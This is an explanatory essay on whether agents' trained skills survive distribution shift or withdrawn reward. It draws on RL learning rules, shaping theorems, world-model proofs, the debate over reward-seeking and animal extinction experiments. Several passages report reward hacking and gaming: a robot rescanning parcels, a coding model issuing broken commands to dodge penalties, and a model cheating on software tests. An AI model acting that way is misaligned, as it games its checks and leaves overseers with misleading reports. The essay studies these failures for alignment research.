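# Do Trained Skills Survive? Agent Competence When the Environment Changes or the Reward Is Withdrawn

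## Skills, rewards and the ways a reward can be taken away

Reinforcement learning is a method of training an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train agents that play video games, steer robots and write software, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety study how well the resulting skills last when conditions change. Psychologists asked much the same question about animals decades earlier.

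During training, an agent meets situations that its designers picked, and its performance is measured. Afterwards it meets new situations, and often nobody measures how well it does. Researchers who study this difference sometimes speak of "removing the reward", but that phrase can mean at least five things, which may affect a skill differently.

### A robot that scans parcels

Suppose a company wants a robot to deliver parcels. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. The policy takes in camera images, a street map and a list of addresses, and outputs commands to the wheels, arm and barcode scanner. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The reward is one point for each parcel the robot scans. After every practice run, a training program changes the weights to make whatever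 the robot did before earning a point more likely.

The company wants parcels to reach customers, but a computer can count scans far more easily than it can check who received what. The scan count therefore serves as a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want and can diverge from it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences. They use the term reward hacking for getting a high reward by exploiting the mismatch, as a robot would if it scanned one parcel forty times on the depot floor.

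The scanner sends a signal to a server, which adds it to a tally, and the training program reads the tally and changes the weights. This path is the reward channel. Engineers can add a second branch that feeds the tally to the robot as an input, so that the policy can respond to the reward during a run without any change in the weights. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes agents like this, which choose each action based on the history of situations, actions and observed rewards. In the paper, ṙ is the true reward, r̂ is the reward the agent observes, and a corruption function maps the first to the second. In its boat-racing example, the two rewards are equal on most routes, but in one loop the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero.

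Then the company sends the robot to another town, with narrower streets and snow. This is a distribution shift, which means any difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets later. A shift and the loss of reward can each happen without the other. If an experiment changes both together, researchers cannot tell which one reduced the agent's performance.

### Five ways to remove the reward

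1. The reward stops and the weights stay fixed. The company switches off the tally and the training program and puts the robot to work. From now on the same input always produces the same action, or at least the same odds of each action. A robot that never had the tally among its inputs has no means of registering that the points have stopped. If it does worse than before, the cause must lie elsewhere, and the new town is the obvious suspect.

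2. The reward stops and learning continues. The training program keeps running, but the scanner's signal no longer reaches it. Now the weights can move, and the skill may go with them. Psychologists call the decline of a learned behaviour under these conditions extinction. Whether an artificial agent declines, and how fast, depends on its learning rule, and also on a detail that is easy to overlook: whether the program records an unscored run as a zero or leaves it out of the data.

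3. Someone hides or falsifies a reward that the agent could observe. This applies only to a robot with the tally among its inputs. The engineers blank the number, or make it climb whatever the robot does. The weights may stay fixed throughout, since what has changed is the information on which the policy acts. If the false number also reaches the training program, it will distort the learning as well, so an experimenter has to say which branch of the channel was cut.

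4. The cue or loophole that earned the reward disappears. Suppose the robot had been scanning the same parcel again and again, and an engineer makes the server ignore repeats. Honest deliveries still earn their points. The robot has lost a shortcut, meaning a cue or trick that earned reward in training without the skill that the designers meant the task to teach. Developers do this to real systems: Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, closed a loophole through which a coding model avoided penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

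5. The agent comes to believe that nothing is at stake. A simple steering network has no beliefs about scoring, so suppose that a language model drives the robot and reads written instructions each morning. Today's instructions say that nobody will count the scans, or that the robot will get full marks whatever it does. The points may in fact keep flowing.

A change of belief like this should matter most to an agent that chooses actions based on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this disposition reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model can skip difficult software tests out of a narrow learned habit, without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it thinks good behaviour will be rewarded. They warn that even with a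 perfect grader, a reward-seeking model could go wrong in situations where grading is absent or can no longer influence it.

Promising a model full marks is called satiation. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares it to feeding someone who might otherwise steal to eat. In the simplest version, developers give the model the maximum reward at the end of every task, provided they have not caught it undermining their control. They add a small bonus for good work to keep the model trying to be useful, because a satiated model might "try less hard". The post is a proposal and treats this as a risk that still has to be tested. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* adds that the model has to be confident it will get the maximum reward regardless of what it does. Announcing full marks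 may not be enough to make the model believe this.

### How language models learn, and when they stop

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights of a large neural network until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of writing. Later, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts mathematics problems, programming tasks and other work with checkable answers, and a verifier (a program or another model) checks each answer and issues the reward. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe further steps, such as fine-tuning on example answers and training on human preferences, and note that developers keep revising a model in successive versions after its release.

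Between versions, though, the weights do not change. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the AI governance group Oxford Martin AIGI, describes the usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job changes none of its weights, and that what looks like memory of earlier chats is a separate database the model can consult. Someone who asks a deployed model to repair a program therefore gets the policy that was trained with the verifier, usually without the verifier running. Ordinary deployment is case 1, in which both the reward and the learning have stopped.

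Providers freeze models for practical reasons. Updating a model in service takes training infrastructure, according to Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*. It also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old abilities, and every update requires new evaluation and safety checks. Some companies update their models anyway. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains the model behind its typing suggestions on users' reactions and releases new versions throughout the day. It calls this unusual, since most providers release a new model every few months. Jackson and colleagues report that the company's coding model, Composer, gets a new version as often as every five hours. Composer is outside case 1, but it isn't an example of extinction either, because it keeps receiving reward. It would become one if users stopped reacting while the updates continued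 and treated the missing reactions as zero reward.

An agent with fixed weights can still change its behaviour if it keeps notes. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells memory software, tested this on 97 simulated banking conversations with four attempts at each. After every attempt, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and could write a rule into an external store for next time. This feedback alone raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times its baseline. When the agent also received the correct solution after a failure, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. Neither model's weights changed. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes such an update as taking the weights θ, a stored state s and some experience, and returning the same θ with a new s. The feedback in the banking test works much like a reward, except that it changes the notes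 instead of the weights. A clean instance of case 1 therefore needs the notes fixed too, because withdrawing the feedback could otherwise change what the agent does later.

### Why a lower score may hide an intact skill

Suppose the robot's daily score drops from 200 points to 20. The scanner may have broken, so that the robot delivers as well as ever but the count is wrong. Mud may be covering the camera. The language model controlling the robot may have read that nobody is counting. Or a bad update may have overwritten the weights that let the robot find its way, which is the only one of these causes that destroys a skill.

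Cognitive scientists have long separated competence from performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. People who accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" still know how to conjugate the verb. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, defining competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. For an agent, competence is what it can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion.

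In a language model the gap can be very wide. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer and then draws one, so an answer can be well within its reach and almost never appear. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget its accessible support. Much reinforcement learning on language models includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and the ideal result of such training is

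q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the pretrained model's probability of giving answer y, R(y) is the reward for that answer, q(y) is its probability after training and β is the strength of the penalty. Take a question to which the model gives only two answers, with the right one a hundred times rarer than the wrong one. If the right answer earns 1, the wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. It ends up roughly 220 times likelier than the wrong one. The success rate has gone from about 1 per cent to over 99, and the model could give the right answer all along.

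Li and Liu use the point against overconfident claims about gains, because better performance alone does not show that training has extended what a model can do. The same arithmetic applies to losses. A model whose success rate drops from 99 per cent to 1 can still produce the right answer, and would probably do so at least once in a few hundred attempts. Sampling many answers is a useful check mainly on questions where lucky guesses are rare, since a model that knows nothing will also eventually pick the right option on a multiple-choice test.

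### Restoring what was missing

A more general test is to restore whatever the agent lost and watch how its performance returns. The engineers could reconnect the scanner, clean the camera, bring back the old instructions, or drive the robot back to the practice town. They should keep the weights fixed at first, because otherwise they could mistake new learning for recovery. If performance returns at once, the agent was competent throughout.

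If the robot no longer shows the skill, researchers switch the training back on and count how many practice runs it needs to relearn it. Psychologists call faster relearning "savings", and a common measure is the share of the original practice that the learner is spared. A robot that originally needed 10,000 runs to learn its way around and now needs 500 has savings of 95 per cent. Savings are a sign that the weights still held part of the skill even though the robot's behaviour no longer showed it. A robot that needs something like 10,000 runs again has kept nothing useful, or never had the skill. Because a robot with months of driving experience will learn almost any route faster than one with random weights, it should be compared with a robot that has similar general experience but never learned this particular task.

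Firestone describes two studies, of infants and chimpanzees, that follow the same logic. Infants drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but they seem to know something about falling when tested with a measure that needs no control of the hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated without support, the infants stared longer at the floating ones. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim to sign. He picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone concludes only that one might "feel safer" in saying that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. He is right to be cautious, because although recovering a skill shows that the competence was there, a failure to recover it may just mean that the experimenter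 restored the wrong thing.

Language models can also recover skills they seem to have lost. Fine-tuning a model on new tasks often lowers its scores on old ones. Hou and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that part of this decline is "spurious forgetting", in which the model still has the underlying knowledge and can recover its lost alignment to the task. Freezing the network's bottom layers during the new training largely prevented this kind of forgetting.

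What to restore depends on what was removed. A robot with fixed weights and no view of the tally will not respond to the return of its points, so the test should restore the old environment. Extinction changes the weights themselves, so the informative measure afterwards is savings, or how much faster the robot relearns the skill than it first learned it. If the engineers closed a loophole, they could let repeat scans count again, but a sharp rise in the score would show only that the trick survived. To find out about deliveries, a skill the robot may never have had, they would have to reward real deliveries and see how long the robot takes to make them.

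### Skill kept, skill misdirected, performance collapsed

The robot now goes to the new town with its weights fixed. In the practice town, every customer happened to have a lit porch, but in the new town the lit porches belong to other people. The robot may still find the right doors, in which case the skill has survived. It may cross traffic as well as before, but climb the steps of the nearest lit porch and leave the parcel with a stranger. Or it may get stuck at the first snowbank.

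Leaving the parcel on the wrong porch is goal misgeneralisation: the agent stays skilful in a new situation but uses its skill for a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. The paper's best-known example is a game-playing agent that learned to reach a coin at the end of each level and still ran to the end when the coin was elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. If the company had rewarded the robot only for true deliveries, training would still not have taught it to tell the right door from a lit porch.

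A robot pursuing the wrong goal and a stalled one both score badly, so distinguishing them requires looking at their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues formalise this distinction by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it comes from a policy pursuing some reward and one in which it comes from a device with no goal. By their criterion, goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and its path is, on average, more probable under the first explanation.

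The difference matters for safety because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one causes accidents. It also affects the remedy. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works and a separate learned estimate of reward. Improving the world model should make the agent less likely to blunder in new surroundings, but if the reward estimate is biased, it could make matters worse by helping the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

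Collapse describes a drop in performance, and the recovery test is needed to tell whether competence was lost too. If a robot stalls in the snow because it never learned to drive in it, but drives perfectly as soon as it returns to the practice town, it has lost no competence.

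## What learning rules and theorems predict

If learning continues after the scanner's signal has gone, and the program records a reward of zero for every run, the effect on the robot's skill depends on the formula that turns rewards into weight changes. Among the common formulas, the effect ranges from a steady decline to no change.

### Four learning rules when every reward is zero

Some agents learn a table of values. In Q-learning, the entry Q(s,a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest entry. After each try, the program moves the entry part of the way towards what it just observed:

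Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α is the step size, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an action used to earn 10 and ends the run, so there is no future term. With r = 0 and α = 0.1, each try now removes a tenth of the action's value, which leaves 10 × 0.9ⁿ after n tries. If the best alternative has a value of 2, the agent keeps choosing the action through the fifteenth try, when its value is 2.06. The sixteenth try lowers it to 1.85, and the agent switches. An observer would see no change in behavior until the switch, although the value had been falling since the first try.

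If the alternative gives no reward either, its value also falls once the agent starts trying it, and both values move towards zero. How much faster the agent relearns depends on how far the values have fallen. If the old reward returns when the trained action's value is 1.85, one rewarded try raises it to 2.67, back above an alternative worth 2. If the value has reached zero, relearning follows the same curve as the first learning. A neural network can relearn faster than a table, because its estimates share weights and some of what it learned about the task may remain after the values have fallen. If the program had discarded the unscored runs instead of recording them as zeros, none of the values would have changed.

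In a longer task, the loss of value spreads backwards from the last step, the only one directly affected by the missing reward. The target for the step before it is γ times the last step's value, so the earlier step's value starts to fall only after the last step's value has fallen. The robot could stop scanning parcels while still driving reliably to the door.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, changes the weights θ by

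Δθ = α Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action likelier, and Gₜ is the total reward from step t onwards. When every G is zero, so is the update, and the skill stays exactly as it was. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, describe the drawback. They trained agents to bid in simulated auctions where a losing bid earns nothing. Once an agent had drifted into bids that almost always lost, it had almost no signal to bring it back. The rule that preserves an intact skill also preserves a broken one.

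Many systems add a critic, a second network that predicts the reward to come. The program uses the gap between prediction and outcome to train both the critic and the policy, which people call the actor in this arrangement:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)
V(s) ← V(s) + α_V δ
θ ← θ + α_π δ ∇ log π(a|s)

If the critic predicts a reward of 1 on the last step of a run but the reward is 0, then δ = −1, and the program makes the agent's last action less likely. With a critic step size of 0.1, the prediction falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and the updates that discourage the agent's actions shrink with it. The values of δ add up to −10. Doubling the critic's step size would halve that total.

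The pushes do limited damage because they apply to every action alike. Suppose an agent has two actions and picks the trained one 99 times in 100. Each push is proportional to the chance that the agent would have chosen differently, so the push against the other action is 99 times as large as each push against the trained one. On average, the 99 small pushes and the one large push cancel. An individual agent may still drift, and in a longer task the critic's errors can favour some actions over others. Kumar and colleagues examined one collapsing agent and found that its critic ranked losing bids above winning ones.

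The cancellation also depends on every action earning the same reward, so for policy-gradient methods the remaining rewards matter at least as much as the withdrawn one. If the robot loses a little reward for the energy used in each metre of driving, standing still becomes the best policy once scans stop earning reward, and the same formula will steadily shift the robot towards it.

Language models often learn through GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which needs no critic. As Verma (2026) explains in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the model answers the same question several times, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

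Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Four answers that score 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages A are +1, −1, −1 and +1. In outline, training then adjusts the weights to increase

average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) + η · H(π)

where ρ is the ratio of the new probability of the model's output to the old one, and clipping keeps any single step from moving that ratio far, typically by no more than 20 per cent. The KL term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over different outputs. Some versions leave out one or both of these extra terms.

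When all eight answers score 0, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and only the penalty and the entropy term can still change the model. Verma's first run received zero reward for 156 steps and learned nothing, because the model could not yet do the task. A model that already has the skill could lose it, because when every answer earns the same reward, the optimum of training with the penalty is the starting model. A model that reinforcement learning had taken from 1 per cent right answers to over 99 would therefore drift back towards 1. If the weights on the penalty and the entropy term, β and η, were both zero, it would stay where it was.

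GRPO behaves very differently when the reward is almost gone rather than completely gone, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the rewards' scale. If seven answers score 0 and a glitch gives the eighth 0.001, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1. Reducing a reward to a thousandth of its size therefore hardly changes GRPO's updates.

### Helper rewards that designers can remove

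In reward shaping, designers add helper rewards to guide an agent early in training, often hoping to remove them later. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

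Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which helper rewards are free of this problem. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent for changes in potential:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the original reward or removing it does not change the optimal policies. Klassen's slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate this with a short corridor where the agent loses 1 for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that goes to the goal. If the potential instead rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back loses an extra 3, and the same two steps total −2, as they would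 with no bonus.

The proof starts from the equation for the value of an action under the best possible play, Q*(s,a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′,a′)], where E is the average over what might happen next. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the same equation for an agent that receives R + F, with the solution Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given situation, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

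Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.) Points for repeat scans may change it, because the robot can collect them again and again without getting anywhere. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about how much of the robot's behaviour will remain when an engineer closes that loophole.

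F also doesn't help when the main reward is missing. If R falls to zero and only F remains, every action in situation s is worth −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. Although F once sped up learning, it now gives the agent no reason to prefer the old skill to anything else.

A half-trained agent lacks protection for another reason. The theorem compares policies and does not describe how a learner reaches one. Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal when the helper is removed. But an agent in the corridor that has never reached the goal has learned only that a step forward gives a reward of 2 and a step back gives −4. Without the helper, both give −1, and nothing in the agent's experience of the real reward favours going forward. If its weights are fixed, it will keep walking forward and probably reach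 the goal. If it continues learning, its preference for forward steps fades, possibly before it first reaches the goal.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that a value learner with a potential-based shaping reward makes the same updates as a learner without one whose starting values already include the potential, Φ(s). An engineer who removes the shaping reward partway through training should therefore add Φ(s) to the learned values at the same moment. Otherwise training resumes from values learned for a different problem.

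### What success in many situations implies

If an agent's weights are fixed when its environment changes, its performance depends on what it has already learned. Two papers from Google DeepMind prove that agents that can handle enough variety must have learned a model of their world.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision. Someone intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value or adding noise to it, and the agent knows which intervention took place but cannot retrain. Its regret is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible one. If regret stays below δ for all such interventions on single variables and all random mixtures of them, then for almost all environments one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything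 that affects the score from the agent's choices alone. The model's errors vanish as δ goes to zero and, for small δ, grow in proportion to it.

The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the robot must choose between a long road and a short one over a bridge, and the short one is worth taking if the bridge is open more than half the time. The experimenters tell the robot that they will close the bridge on some fraction of days and leave it to the weather on the others. They raise the fraction until the robot changes its choice, which happens at 37.5 per cent. They can then infer from the robot's choices alone that the weather leaves the bridge open on 80 per cent of the other days, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

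Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals and leave the environment alone. Their agent receives instructions made up of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, with up to n sub-goals in sequence. They assume that its chance of success on any of these is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Its policy then determines the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

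√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.035 when n is 501, so agents that succeed at longer tasks must have learned more accurate models. The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 51, the permitted error is 0.022, more than twice the probability, so a robot could satisfy the bound without having learned that a certain patch of road occasionally freezes. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if it pursues only goals settled by its next step.

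Their premise is demanding because it requires some success on every achievable goal of the given length. They tested agents that don't meet it, in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities from the agents with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n. Good average performance on long tasks seems to be enough, at least in a small world.

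Both theorems assume an agent that has already performed well in a wide range of situations, so someone who has only seen an agent do well in training cannot use them to predict whether its skills will survive. In the practice town, a robot that goes to lit porches and one that finds the right address have identical records. Richens and Everitt add that some knowledge may be impossible to get from the training data. Even unlimited observations of two variables are generally not enough to tell which causes the other, unless someone intervenes or makes further assumptions. An agent trained on such data will lack the model it needs, however long it trains.

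The 2024 theorem implies that an agent without a good causal model must do badly under some intervention. It does not identify that intervention or predict whether the agent will ever encounter it. It also does not predict whether the agent would lose its skill or apply it to the wrong goal.

A robot that handles every kind of errand in the practice town has also not shown that it can cope with another town. Richens and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They construct an agent that achieves every goal in its own environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. That missing knowledge can matter as soon as someone intervenes on one of the variables.

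The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that do not change the environment, which excludes driving, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend it. The 2025 theorem assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely and whose transition probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that the agent observes only partly. In both DeepMind papers, "learned a model" means only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. The term "world model" is also loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even an ordinary policy can count as implicitly containing one.

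Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is sufficient to find good policies for any objective defined on the same variables. An agent with fixed weights that has such a model therefore keeps all the knowledge it needs for the old task when the reward is withdrawn, though it may not continue to do the task.

### Whether an agent pursues its reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues against assuming that an agent trained on reward wants reward and will stop working without it. He limits the argument to methods like REINFORCE, where reward strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action. The reward multiplies the change in the weights and need not be among the policy's inputs.

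Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting away trash. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing trash and bins, so the update strengthens its responses to them. The robot may later work out that the button alters its weights, but this gives it no motive to press the button, because training has never strengthened a decision made to get the button pressed. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He expects trained agents to care about reward weakly, if at all.

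Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He also rejects appeals to convergence theorems, which guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. These theorems assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough to discover every source of reward, but a real-world agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

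If Turner is right about a particular robot and its weights are fixed, it will keep putting away trash after the button is gone, even if it is told that nobody is scoring. Its goal is less certain, since its behavior in a room with other red objects might show that it was pursuing redness. His argument thus predicts durable skills more confidently than correct goals. It does not imply that the skills will survive if training continues with zero reward, because the update formulas act on the weights whatever the agent pursues.

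In a reply to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern objected that a learning rule of this kind can produce a policy that does pursue reward. Suppose there are two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs to pull left. If the weights are then frozen and the rewards swapped, the network will keep pulling left forever. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can instead be trained with the history of its own rewards as input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even though its weights are still frozen, because it has learned from past swaps that a run of failures is a sign of another swap.

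This seriously limits Turner's conclusion. It also implies that if both levers stopped giving reward, the simple network would keep pulling the same lever, while the recurrent one would abandon a lever it had pulled correctly for thousands of rounds. The recurrent network's performance would collapse even though it had lost no competence, and it should recover soon after the rewards returned. Predicting what a frozen agent will do without reward requires knowing whether it can observe reward and whether training taught it to respond to reward.

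Other systems use a score every time they act. A second reply in the same discussion gives the example of best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates n answers and a separate reward model selects the one it scores highest. Without the reward model, answer quality immediately drops to that of an ordinary sample, although the language model is unchanged.

Commenters on Turner's essay argued that wherever reward and task diverge, a capable policy that does whatever it expects to earn reward will outscore one that tries to complete the task, and training favours the higher scorer. On this view, an agent comes to pursue the task itself only if the reward matched it almost perfectly throughout training. Turner expects an agent to first acquire goals such as putting away trash. He argues that a clever agent with that goal would then avoid pressing the reward button, because doing so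 would change what it cares about. The disagreement is about how early, and how often, training exposes an agent to rewards it can earn without doing the task.

Turner's position is weaker for language models. They are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already reason about reward in ways that training can strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He has since said that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, though he still doubts that ordinary training will produce it spontaneously. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay favourably, considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and cites Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on software tests. Turner regards such cheating as exploiting a badly specified task, which an agent can do without valuing the score.

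Some of the dispute is about what "reward" refers to. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a 2023 reply, restates the claim more cautiously: a system running a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximise the reward function. A commenter there distinguishes two things such a system might maximise, the quantity the reward function describes and the number that arrives through the reward channel. The two look the same while the channel works. If the tally on the parcel robot's display is blanked, a robot that maximises scans will keep scanning parcels, while one that maximises the displayed number will have no reason to.

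## Animal experiments on withdrawn rewards

The simplest policy-gradient rule learns nothing from a run without reward, and many psychologists of the 1920s expected much the same of rats. They thought that rats learned when food strengthened a connection between a stimulus and a response. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of this research, describes a popular analogy of the period, a telephone switchboard that connects signals from the senses to movements. The American psychologist Edward Tolman disagreed. He thought that rats also learned the layout of a maze and would use this knowledge once they had a reason to.

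### Rats with no reason to hurry

Tolman and Charles Honzik tested the idea in 1930, using a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions. Hungry rats ran it once a day, and the experimenters counted each entry into a blind alley as an error. One group found food at the end every day and a second group never did. A third found food only from day 11 onwards. A fourth group, which textbooks often leave out, found food for the first ten days and none after that.

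The rats that always found food made fewer and fewer errors. The unfed rats also improved somewhat (Ormrod, 2008, *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*), but they remained well behind. The third group got its first meal on day 11, after running the maze, so the food could not affect its errors until day 12. That day it did as well as the rats that had eaten every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data. Ormrod adds that it later did better than them. If food was needed to build the connections, one meal had as much effect as the other group's eleven. Tolman proposed that the rats had been learning the route all along without showing it, which psychologists call latent learning.

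The rats in the fourth group made more errors after the food was removed, although the maze had not changed. The third group's results make it more likely that these rats still knew the route but had stopped bothering to follow it, though the extra errors alone could also mean that they were losing the skill. Returning their food would test this directly.

A worse reward can have a similar effect. Ormrod describes an experiment by Elliott in which some rats ran a maze for bran mash, a favourite food, and others for sunflower seeds. The bran group ran faster. On the tenth day Elliott switched the bran group to seeds, and it became slower than the rats that had received seeds throughout. Both groups now earned the same food, so the present reward cannot explain the difference. Tolman proposed that the switched rats expected something better.

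Critics have questioned how much of this learning happened without reward. *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory, notes that getting out of the maze was a small reward for the unfed rats. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and listed as an error the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. This objection weakens Tolman's theory of learning more than it weakens the distinction between competence and performance. Even if a small reward taught the rats the route, their error counts before day 11 greatly understated what they knew.

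Tolman also believed that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. In a later experiment, he and his colleagues blocked a familiar path to food and offered 18 others, and the rats most often chose one that seemed to lead straight to the food. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, pooled the attempts to repeat this experiment and found that the result replicates poorly, with little evidence that rats take shortcuts. The 1930 result does not depend on a map, since a rat that had only memorised the correct turns could have improved just as suddenly.

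### Extinction without erasure

When food stops following a lever press, a rat often presses harder or faster for a while. Its presses then become less frequent, with longer pauses between them. An influential model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 describes learning of this kind with the equation

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

where V is the strength of the learned association, αβ sets the speed of learning, and λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. Without the outcome, λ is zero, and V shrinks by a constant fraction on each trial, like the entries in a Q-learning table. In this model, extinction erases what the animal learned.

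Ivan Pavlov had already trained dogs to salivate at a signal for food, then repeatedly given the signal without feeding them until they stopped salivating. When he let them rest and gave the signal again, some of the salivation came back. The equation cannot produce this effect, because V changes only during trials. Psychologists call it spontaneous recovery, and they have found it in many species and tasks.

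A change of place can also bring back an extinguished response. If an animal learns a response in one chamber and the experimenter extinguishes it in another, the response often returns when the animal goes back to the first chamber. Mark Bouton argued that extinction leaves the original learning intact and teaches the animal something new, roughly that the response no longer produces a reward in that place at that time.

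Animals usually relearn an extinguished response in fewer trials than they first needed. This effect, called savings, also suggests that the original skill survives extinction. Bouton found cases where relearning was slow after very long extinction, but this does not necessarily mean that the skill was lost, because the animal may also have to overcome what it learned during extinction.

Animals that received food for only some of their presses usually go on pressing longer after the food stops than animals that received it every time. A simple value table predicts the opposite, since occasional food gives the action a lower value at the time the food stops. A common explanation is that an animal used to unrewarded presses takes longer to notice the change. The same would hold for a recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, because a few failures in a row are weak evidence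 of a change if failures were common in training.

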